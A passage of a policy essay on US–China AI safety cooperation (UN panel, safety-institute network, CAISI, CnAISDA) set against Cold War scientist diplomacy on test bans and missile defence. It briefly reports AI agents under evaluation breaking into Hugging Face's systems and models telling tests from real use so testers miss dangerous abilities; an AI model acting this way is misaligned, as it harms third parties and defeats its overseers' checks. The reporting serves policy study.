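Experts at a policy dialogue in July thought the two reports were converging on the same risks, such as biological weapons, lost jobs and threats to people's autonomy. This agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent teams would be, because Bengio leads both efforts, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel, were also senior advisers to the 2026 Report. Bengio also helps convene IDAIS, so an attack on his credibility in Washington or Beijing would damage all three channels.

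In September the UN Scientific Panel on AI showed that it could work quickly. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, the panel published its assessment of the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), without waiting for the final edit. The panel wrote that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat uncertainty about the future as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

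### What a published assessment can carry

Shared definitions may be the most useful thing either report offers American and Chinese experts. The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had worked on the same phrase in Munich in February, and in May Xiao Qian, one of its Chinese organisers, was still asking for a dialogue on terminology.

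The International AI Safety Report can help with the Chinese word *anquan* in a similar way. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. An American and a Chinese official who disagree about what "AI safety" covers could still establish, without first accepting the other government's vocabulary, that both are worried about risks such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack.

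Experts can also start a meeting from findings that both sides have had a chance to dispute. For example, the 2026 edition reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. If a Chinese developer says its model passed every test, an American colleague can ask how the developer dealt with this problem. The question does not imply that Chinese tests are worse than American ones, because the finding applies to both.

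But neither report offers much of what a private conversation can. Both rely on research that has already been released, so they cannot include a company's unpublished account of a dangerous model until the company shares it. The reports therefore add little on the measure of willingness to disclose. Panel members do meet, and Zeng and Khan could have talked informally, but a meeting with more than thirty nominees and a draft to discuss is a poor place to pass a confidential message. The reports also make no recommendations, so officials could not take a ready proposal from them after a shock.

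Pugwash participants, by contrast, could discuss ideas privately and suggest measures to their governments, but they had no scientific assessment that was kept up to date and reviewed by both sides. Their conference statements were a poor substitute because they combined physics with politics, so a State Department official who disliked the politics had an excuse to ignore the physics too.

In 1983, Evgeny Velikhov's committee wrote to American scientists to ask whether they still thought missile defences were futile. A regularly updated assessment might have made the question unnecessary, but the letter also showed the Americans that influential people in Moscow wanted to talk.

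## The network of AI safety institutes and China's absence from it

AI safety institutes are government-run or government-backed bodies whose specialists test, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers let them test some models before release, so they can examine models that no published assessment covers. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and was renamed again in 2026. CAISI announced in 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers take part voluntarily and CAISI cannot block a release, but a president can ask its officials what an unreleased model can do.

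### Ten members and three joint tests

The US Commerce and State departments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which became chair. The network's mission statement described the members' institutes as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the meeting that it would not be smart to advance AI as quickly as possible "just because we can", TIME reported.

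The members had already tested a model together. According to a 2024 fact sheet on the network's launch from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, American, British and Singaporean specialists led the exercise. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, use of several languages and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They mainly learned that small differences in method could change the results, so two governments might disagree about how dangerous a model is only because they tested it differently.

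The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders of the exercise and every other member except the United States as a participant. The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests, according to the department.

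In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States hosted the meeting and remained a member, but CAISI (2026) said afterwards that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, a very different tone from Raimondo's.

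Under its new name, the network has concentrated on how to test AI models. Members set out their first points of agreement before the India AI summit of February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They met again in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine-learning conference. That month they finished their guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it. The guidance covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability, since a low score may only mean that the tester prompted the model poorly. The members plan to work on agents next.

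Three institutes also published their own papers. Singapore's paper explains how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it, and France's covers how to set priorities when money and time are short. Canada's paper argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons and ways to get around safeguards. Anyone considering what to share with China would face much the same choice about what to withhold.

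### Security, standards and the White House

Both original institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the Trump administration renamed the American one in June 2025, after its founding director had resigned, but it kept many of its core functions. The American turn towards security had begun under Biden. On the day the network launched, the US institute announced a taskforce with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and others to test models for military and cyber risks.

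The two institutes have fared differently since then. Britain's grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. By November the head of CAISI's parent agency was also CAISI's acting director.

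In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out that month's executive order on access to unreleased models. Under the order, security agencies lead classified tests of models' hacking abilities, with CAISI's help. In August, the government finished its framework for testing the most advanced models but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

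The administration has since renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and moved it closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would work under Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could now soften or suppress findings that technology companies dislike. Others expect the move to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both may be right, since officials who work near the president can reach him more easily but may find it harder to convince outsiders that their findings are independent.

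### Testing a rival's models

Most of what outsiders know about CAISI's work with Chinese technology comes from its reports on Chinese models. The first, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models lagged on performance, cost, security and adoption, and presented the results as a national security concern, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. A later report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also measured how often the model censored its answers in Chinese and how many people had downloaded it.

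In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, CAISI (2026) adapted a method examiners use to compare students who have taken different tests. It gave each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that a model completes a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a stronger model succeeds more often. CAISI fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests and concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

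DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44 per cent against 78 on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. CAISI took some care to be fair. It chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

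Keeping test questions private stops developers from training their models on them. But DeepSeek's engineers then cannot repeat the tests, so they have to trust CAISI's scores. The reports do little to build that trust when they present market share alongside risks. A Chinese developer could act on a finding that its safeguards fail, but might see the download figures as advertising for American competitors.

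In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested a newer Moonshot model and published their results a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the best American ones at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Chinese experts would very much like to know what those models can do without safeguards, and the two institutes are among the few organizations outside the companies that know. The report appeared after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, so the pause evidently did not cover everything.

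Foreign tests also supply information that Chinese companies rarely publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those 31 had results published by the launch date. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the count includes older, much weaker models.

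Someone who works for the rival side can still be a good contact. Many of the Americans whom Soviet scientists valued at Pugwash had built nuclear weapons or advised on their use, and their knowledge was part of their appeal. The Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable to any serious discussion with China about testing, but politically awkward as a formal counterpart because its reports on Chinese companies are sometimes politicised. A Chinese specialist could probably have a useful discussion with CAISI about methods, but would find it harder to accept a private warning about a Chinese model, since the specialist's superiors might suspect that CAISI's next public report would make the same point.

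### CnAISDA

China had no national institute when the network began. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the IDAIS conveners, had called for one in July 2024 so that China could take part. In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified several government-linked bodies that already did similar work. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete to become the national institute.

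In February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a grouping of existing institutions that let the government avoid choosing one over the others. Members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. So does the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development interests.

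Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, described CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the other institutes and said it had government support, but did not specify from which part of the government. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the economic planning agency. In 2025 they found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs doubted that it was an organisation at all, since it had no secretariat or executive body. Its name puts "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

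CnAISDA does not test models, although several of its members do. Their tests check for risks ranging from harm to China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, and outsiders cannot always judge the tests' quality. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results were similar to his company's. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the government is also building its own safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and invented facts.

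CnAISDA appears to have modest influence on companies in China. In 2024, an industry alliance linked to CAICT persuaded seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to sign safety commitments. When companies repeated the commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, DeepSeek was absent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

CnAISDA's members have had some contact with the network's members. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to the Asia Society, however, neither CAISI nor other US agencies have engaged seriously with China's safety experts, even at international meetings that both attended.

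### Whether to admit China

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presented CnAISDA's launch as a bid to be included in international AI safety discussions. By July 2026 the network still had its original ten members. India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, was also not a member, so China's absence may be partly due to a general reluctance or failure to expand the network.

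MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the network left China out. People all over the world can download powerful Chinese models, so a testing standard that Chinese developers ignore will miss much of the risk. The Llama exercise is another reason to include China. Ten friendly governments had to work to get comparable results from one model, so American and Chinese testers will probably get conflicting results unless they compare methods. CnAISDA also appears willing. Its founding text calls for safety institutes to lead discussions of common risks and share good practice, though with the United Nations at the centre.

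Opponents can point to the danger of teaching a rival too much, since anyone who knows exactly how to test whether a model can design a pathogen knows something about how to build one that can. US export law is also an obstacle, because the Beijing Academy is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. It is also unclear who would occupy China's seat, since CnAISDA apparently has no staff to send and cannot commit its members to anything. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing supports CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. If so, China could gain standing from membership without testing its own models any better.

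Because the network's known work consists largely of published methods, the worry about secrets is weaker than it first appears, but membership would also give China little that it cannot already read. The uncertainty about who would represent China is a more serious problem. Beijing could solve it by choosing an institution that tests models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Observer status would avoid some of these difficulties. Chinese testers could attend sessions on methods and leave before members discussed anything sensitive. The network set a partial precedent when it invited scientists from non-member governments to its first meeting. Observers could build the acquaintances that the two countries' testers now lack, but they would have no say in the guidance.

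Parallel testing would require even less agreement. A Chinese laboratory and a member institute could run the same tests on the same open-weight model, each on its own computers, and compare results. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased system. Nor would either have to trust the other's figures, because each could repeat the other's tests. Singapore would be a natural partner, given its experience with the Beijing Academy and with leading joint tests.

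The two governments could also share methods without involving the network. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts in American and Chinese agencies to meet regularly and exchange testing practices without bargaining over them. Singer would let them discuss how to organise a red team, but not the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge they give to models. The official dialogue announced in September 2026 could host such exchanges.

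In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a way to decide what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to have it. In practice, people will disagree about the percentages, and Sheehan suggests discussing only general approaches where the details are too risky to share. He calls his idea "AI safety in parallel", because each country would act in its own interest without waiting for the other. He thinks Americans could tell from a long technical conversation whether the Chinese side had really thought about a risk, though he does not expect them to believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes it seriously.

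### Institute staff beside Cold War scientists

If the three CAISI officials do report to Kratsios and Cairncross, they will be about two steps from the president. None of the American scientists at IDAIS has a comparable position. The officials also see information that outsiders do not, as the members of Eisenhower's and Kennedy's science advisory committee did.

But committee members were free to criticise their government at Pugwash, whereas CAISI's staff represent the United States at the network's meetings. In that respect they are more like the Soviet delegates, whose personal views were hard to tell from official ones.

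CAISI's staff have also had little chance to form lasting relationships with Chinese colleagues. Doty led the American side of his group for more than a decade, whereas two CAISI directors left between April and July 2026. The network's meetings let its members' specialists get to know one another, but most of them come from friendly countries. Cold War scientists had less official support, but their meetings included both Americans and Soviets.

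China's institutions are better connected to the unofficial dialogues. Yao helps convene IDAIS and helped build CnAISDA, and two CAICT employees have signed IDAIS statements. If an IDAIS participant in London described a new way that models deceive their testers, people in China's counterpart institute could hear about it directly. On the American side, one of the professors would probably have to take the news to CAISI.

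## How Cold War scientists carried proposals, and where they failed

In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London signed a proposal for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. By December the Soviet government had presented a version of it at the official talks in Geneva. The proposal got there quickly but changed on the way, and an informal conversation about inspections left Khrushchev expecting a deal that Washington had never offered. Later, American arguments against missile defence took eight years to be reflected in a treaty, while the first seismic monitoring station near a Soviet test site was working within six weeks of the agreement to set it up.

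### Sealed stations for a test ban

The dispute in 1962 was about underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismographs recorded many events that nobody could classify with certainty. The Americans wanted to inspect some of the sites, but the Soviets objected that inspectors would spy. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

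The United States based its demand on a formula of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had said that their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20. Moscow had offered three inspections in August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, but withdrew the offer in November 1961 and then rejected inspections altogether.

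To get around this, the six scientists in London suggested sealed automatic stations, soon known as "black boxes", that would record seismic activity without a foreign crew. An international authority would check the records periodically. As FAS reminded its members, the United States had already suggested that unmanned stations might supplement staffed ones. Jacobson and Stein's history of the negotiations, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), quotes the scientists' prediction that an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections". The Soviet signers had therefore conceded that some inspections would be necessary, at a time when their government would accept none.

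In early November, there were hints in New York, Moscow and Geneva that the Soviet government might take up the idea. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament on 22 November that the boxes had limitations but deserved careful consideration (Hansard, 1962). On 3 December the Soviet delegation in Geneva proposed them, and a week later it named three sites. It also agreed that foreigners could help deliver and replace the boxes. Jacobson and Stein consider this a significant step because the Soviet government had refused for a year to admit any foreigners to monitor a test ban.

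But the Soviet government had dropped the scientists' main condition. It said the boxes would make inspections unnecessary, whereas the scientists had said only that the boxes would reduce the number of inspections. Hansard also records a British minister's reply in Parliament that unmanned stations could not identify every event and that some inspections would still be needed. The two sides also wanted the boxes for different purposes. In January 1963 the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said they were meant to check the readings of national seismic stations, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*. The Americans wanted them in the most earthquake-prone areas, where they could help show that a suspicious event was only an earthquake.

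Neither leader knew exactly where the idea had come from. Khrushchev described it to Kennedy as a British proposal that the Americans had accepted. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy answered that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, that the American signers had spoken only for themselves, and that none of them was a seismologist. The Soviet signers, however, included Yuri Riznichenko, a geophysicist who had taken part in official technical talks. Henry Kissinger and Bertrand Russell also disagreed about the scheme in the *New York Times*, and the Russell Archives hold a letter in which Joseph Rotblat tried to correct the record.

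### How "a small number" became three

In late October 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, met privately in Washington with the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov, whom he knew from Pugwash. Wiesner wanted Moscow to accept the principle of inspection again so that negotiations could restart. According to Jacobson and Stein, he told Fedorov he was confident that if the Soviets accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could lower its demand for at least 12. Some American scientists had already suggested privately at the London conference that very few inspections would satisfy the West.

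Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, was having a similar conversation with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean gave his version the following February in a letter that the State Department transmitted as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). When Kuznetsov asked in October whether the Americans could accept two or three inspections, Dean replied "emphatically no", but said the Americans would be reasonable if Moscow accepted inspections in principle. In November Kuznetsov reminded him that he had spoken of a "small" number. Dean explained that he meant a number closer to eight or ten than to two or three.

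Khrushchev nevertheless wrote to Kennedy on 19 December offering two or three inspections a year, and stated that Dean had said two to four would be enough. He later said he had told the Soviet Council of Ministers that the Americans would sign a complete test ban in return for three inspections, and had persuaded it to agree. Kennedy was delighted that Moscow had again accepted the principle of inspections. But he replied that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten, and that this was already a large reduction from the earlier American demand of 12 to 20.

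An honest listener could easily have made this mistake. An American official in 1962 would have taken a "small" number to mean anything below 12, but a Soviet official could well have taken it to mean three, because Moscow had offered three before and Western diplomats kept urging it to return to that position. Wiesner had good reason not to name a number, since he had no authority to negotiate one, but this left Fedorov to supply his own.

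Wiesner's access made the misunderstanding more serious. Moscow might have ignored a vague remark from an ordinary professor, but Wiesner worked for the president. The Soviets cited his conversation at Geneva as evidence that Washington had broken its word, and the Western delegates never denied the Soviet account. Jacobson and Stein think this damaged the American case with the eight non-aligned countries at the talks, which had heard Wiesner explain the technical evidence.

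Khrushchev misread government officials as well as scientists. Dean was a government negotiator with instructions, and his careful explanation in November failed to correct the impression. In a letter in late September, Khrushchev had also welcomed Kennedy's supposed agreement to a moratorium on underground tests. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* records Kennedy and his advisers puzzling over that letter. The confusion apparently arose from an unwritten private message sent through the president's brother Robert.

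The two governments tried to narrow their differences in January 1963. They agreed on three sites for black boxes in each country, but the Americans wanted more. FAS described the official American view of the boxes as cautious. In February the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections. Wiesner thought five would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work, according to Burr and Montford. But Khrushchev would not accept more than three. He later claimed that he could not ask his colleagues for a second concession after assuring them that the first would bring a treaty.

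The misunderstanding used up the one concession Khrushchev felt able to make, though it probably did not prevent a complete test ban by itself. The Soviets also refused to discuss how inspections would work. In May 1963, Senator Joseph Clark's staff estimated that at most 57 senators would support a treaty with seven inspections, ten short of the two-thirds majority it needed. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986), Wiesner said that the exact number "really didn't matter", since most of his colleagues doubted that anyone would ever carry out even one inspection. He blamed domestic opposition in both countries. Wiesner had an interest in playing down the number, but the Senate estimate supports him.

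### What Norman Cousins repaired

A session of the Dartmouth Conference, founded by the magazine editor Norman Cousins, began in Andover, Massachusetts, on the night Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. The Americans asked their Soviet guests whether they wanted to fly home, but both groups chose to continue. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986* (1986), Cousins recalled that the meeting became "something of a minor clearing house" between the two sides and passed on a message from Khrushchev. Pope John XXIII also got in touch.

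In December 1962 Cousins went to Moscow on a private mission for the Vatican and spoke at length with Khrushchev. When he returned, he reported to Secretary of State Rusk. Rusk's *Memorandum of Conversation* with Cousins records that a Soviet contact named Zhukov said Khrushchev had believed three inspections would satisfy Washington. This was useful because American officials had first taken the claim about Dean for an error in a hastily written letter, and Zhukov's account suggested that Khrushchev had made the offer in good faith.

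Cousins saw Khrushchev again in April 1963, after Kennedy asked him to assure the Soviet leader that the president really wanted a treaty. Kennedy also wrote to Khrushchev directly that month, insisting in his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that no American representative had ever offered three inspections. He added that he respected the Soviet representatives too and believed there had been "an honest misunderstanding", an explanation that allowed both leaders to stop arguing about who had lied.

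On his return, Cousins wrote to Kennedy that a speech about peace might affect Soviet policy. Kennedy gave one at American University in Washington on 10 June, and Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. The historian Peter Kuznick, in *Peace For All Time*, credits Cousins with making the thaw between the two leaders possible. Jacobson and Stein note that Kennedy had already decided to speak about peace that spring, and they credit Cousins only with contributing to the timing.

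Cousins helped repair Khrushchev's opinion of Kennedy's motives, but he could not reconcile the two positions on inspections. By June, Khrushchev appeared to have withdrawn his offer of two or three inspections. The three nuclear powers then gave up on a complete ban, and on 5 August they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

This treaty needed neither inspectors nor black boxes because it still allowed underground tests. British Pugwash (2025) maintains that the 1962 meeting and the discussions that followed influenced it. They may have helped to keep the governments talking, but the scientists' proposal was about underground tests, which the treaty did not cover. Other reasons for the agreement were stronger. The Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, and both countries were running out of things to learn from atmospheric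 tests. In May, 34 senators had also sponsored a resolution for a partial ban, written mainly by Thomas Dodd, who had called the Pugwash meetings "communist conclaves".

Wiesner and Fedorov had ample access and enough trust to speak frankly, and a crisis had made their leaders receptive, but they had no ready proposal. The scientists in London had not agreed how many boxes the system needed or how many inspections "very few" meant, so each government chose the numbers that suited it.

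### Missile defence, from Udaipur to the ABM Treaty

The American case against missile defence depended on how the other side would react. Suppose a country believes it must be able to land 100 warheads on its rival to deter an attack. If the rival builds a defence that stops half of incoming warheads, the country can build 200. Extra warheads and decoys are generally cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, so both sides spend more and neither is safer. A weak defence might also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, because it might stop the few missiles the enemy had left, even though it could not stop a full attack.

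In early 1964 the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, an engineer who had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, presented arguments of this kind against missile defence at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Mikhail Millionshchikov disagreed and, according to British Pugwash, argued for a Soviet missile defence. His view was understandable, because the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and many Soviet citizens would have found it strange to hear that protecting cities was dangerous.

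Paul Doty's American–Soviet study group took up the subject that June. Its first full session covered anti-missile systems, the spread of nuclear weapons and international tension, and the group held a follow-up meeting in Moscow in March 1965, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. These meetings let American scientists repeat the argument to many of the same people, and gave Soviet scientists time to consider it without having to change their minds in public.

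For at least three years the discussions had no visible effect on the Soviet leadership. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it, insisting that defences were moral and that the problem was weapons that kill people. The scientists had not won in Washington either. Three months later McNamara, who doubted the value of missile defence, announced that the United States would build a light system, officially to defend against China.

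Doty and his colleagues therefore arrived in Moscow in December with an awkward position to explain. Even so, the National Security Archive's record shows that the two sides included ways of reducing anti-missile systems and "keeping them thin" among the questions for discussion. The Soviet co-chairman was Millionshchikov, who had defended such systems at Udaipur less than four years earlier. Agreeing to discuss a limit did not mean accepting one, but senior Soviet scientists were now willing to consider restrictions on both countries' missile defences, and they did so in front of defence officials.

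The Soviet government announced in June 1968 that it was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Soviet negotiators turned out to be keen to restrict defences. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site.

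Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* credits American scientists with helping to persuade their Soviet colleagues, and so contributing to the treaty. The best support for this is a 1983 letter in which Velikhov's committee gave American physicists the same credit. The committee had reason to flatter them, since it opposed Reagan's new programme and wanted American allies. But some of the people it wrote to would have known if the story was false.

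The Soviet government also had reasons for signing that had little to do with scientists' arguments. Its missile defence system around Moscow was costly and of doubtful value, and the United States had begun to build one that might work much better. In August 1969, three months before the talks opened, the US Senate narrowly approved a larger deployment. Even a Soviet leader who still thought defences were moral could prefer a treaty to a technological race his country might lose.

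According to a discussion of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of the treaty, the meetings, if they had any effect, led Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits and to want a broad agreement. But the meetings probably weren't necessary for the treaty, it argues, because the Soviets might have been bargained into similar limits anyway. On this view, the scientists may have affected how quickly and willingly Moscow agreed to limits it might have accepted eventually.

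Trust probably mattered more in the ABM case than in the test ban. Soviet scientists heard an unwelcome argument from the same Americans for years and could check it against their own calculations. Because they had access to defence officials, they could then bring it to the government. But the two governments had a reason to use the argument only once both countries had systems to give up. By then Soviet specialists knew the American reasoning well enough to discuss it in detail, which they had not been ready to do in 1964.

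### Monitors near Semipalatinsk

By 1986 the two governments were arguing about underground tests again. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said it could not reliably verify a ban. Some American scientists thought this objection was out of date and wanted to prove it by placing instruments on Soviet soil.

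Velikhov already had close contacts among them. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and former chair of the Federation of American Scientists, told Metta Spencer in *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei* (1995) that he had visited Moscow about thirty times since 1983. After a workshop there in May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Thomas Cochran, a nuclear physicist who led the NRDC's nuclear programme, negotiated the agreement and described this work in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987).

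The agreement of 28 May provided for three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) explains that the stations were meant to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a ban, and to improve estimates of the size of explosions under an existing limit of 150 kilotons. The stations in the Soviet Union were to be within 125 miles of the test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists would set up the Nevada stations on land that the government did not own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*.

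Researchers from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, as they report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues). Pairs of American scientists were to take turns living and working there, near the place where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, in a project initially planned for one year. This was more access than Moscow had offered in 1962, when it proposed only sealed boxes that Soviet aircraft would deliver to sites it chose.

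Velikhov described the project as non-governmental, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a newspaper report from that July on Papers Past. This was true of the American side, but the Soviet Party leadership had approved the work and put Velikhov in charge, according to a document published by George Washington University. The leadership also told the Party's propaganda department to promote what it called a new move in test control, with a *Pravda* interview and a television report from one of the monitoring stations.

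The American seismologists knew they were helping a Soviet campaign. One told the Los Angeles Times that he strongly suspected the Soviets' reasons were not just scientific, but that the experiments could still be valuable. He did not have to believe his hosts, because he could judge the instruments' readings for himself. The arrangement therefore required less personal trust than the conversation between Wiesner and Fedorov, which depended on what each man thought the other meant.

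At first there were no Soviet nuclear tests for the stations to record, but the stations collected earthquake signals and background noise, which the scientists needed to learn how seismic waves travelled through the region. The seismologist Jonathan Berger was pleased with the amount of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*. In September 1987 the Americans and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region to measure how sensitive the stations were.

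The project did not persuade the United States to stop testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. But in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in an official joint experiment. In 1990 they agreed on new rules for verifying the 150-kiloton limit. These rules allowed each country to carry out inspections and seismic monitoring inside the other. The private stations had shown that Moscow would accept such monitoring.

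It is harder to establish whether the private project caused the official one. In an abstract for iCHSTM (2013), a congress on the history of science, a historian notes that the geophysics was not especially difficult and that academics had already been discussing it. Yet official relations improved after the experiments, and the historian asks whether this was a coincidence. Most plausibly, Gorbachev wanted better relations anyway, and the scientists gave him an easy and visible way to prove he would accept foreign monitors. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (2018), observe that unreliable monitoring had been both a real source of distrust and a pretext for delay. Better instruments could reduce the distrust, but a government that wanted to keep testing could still find another pretext.

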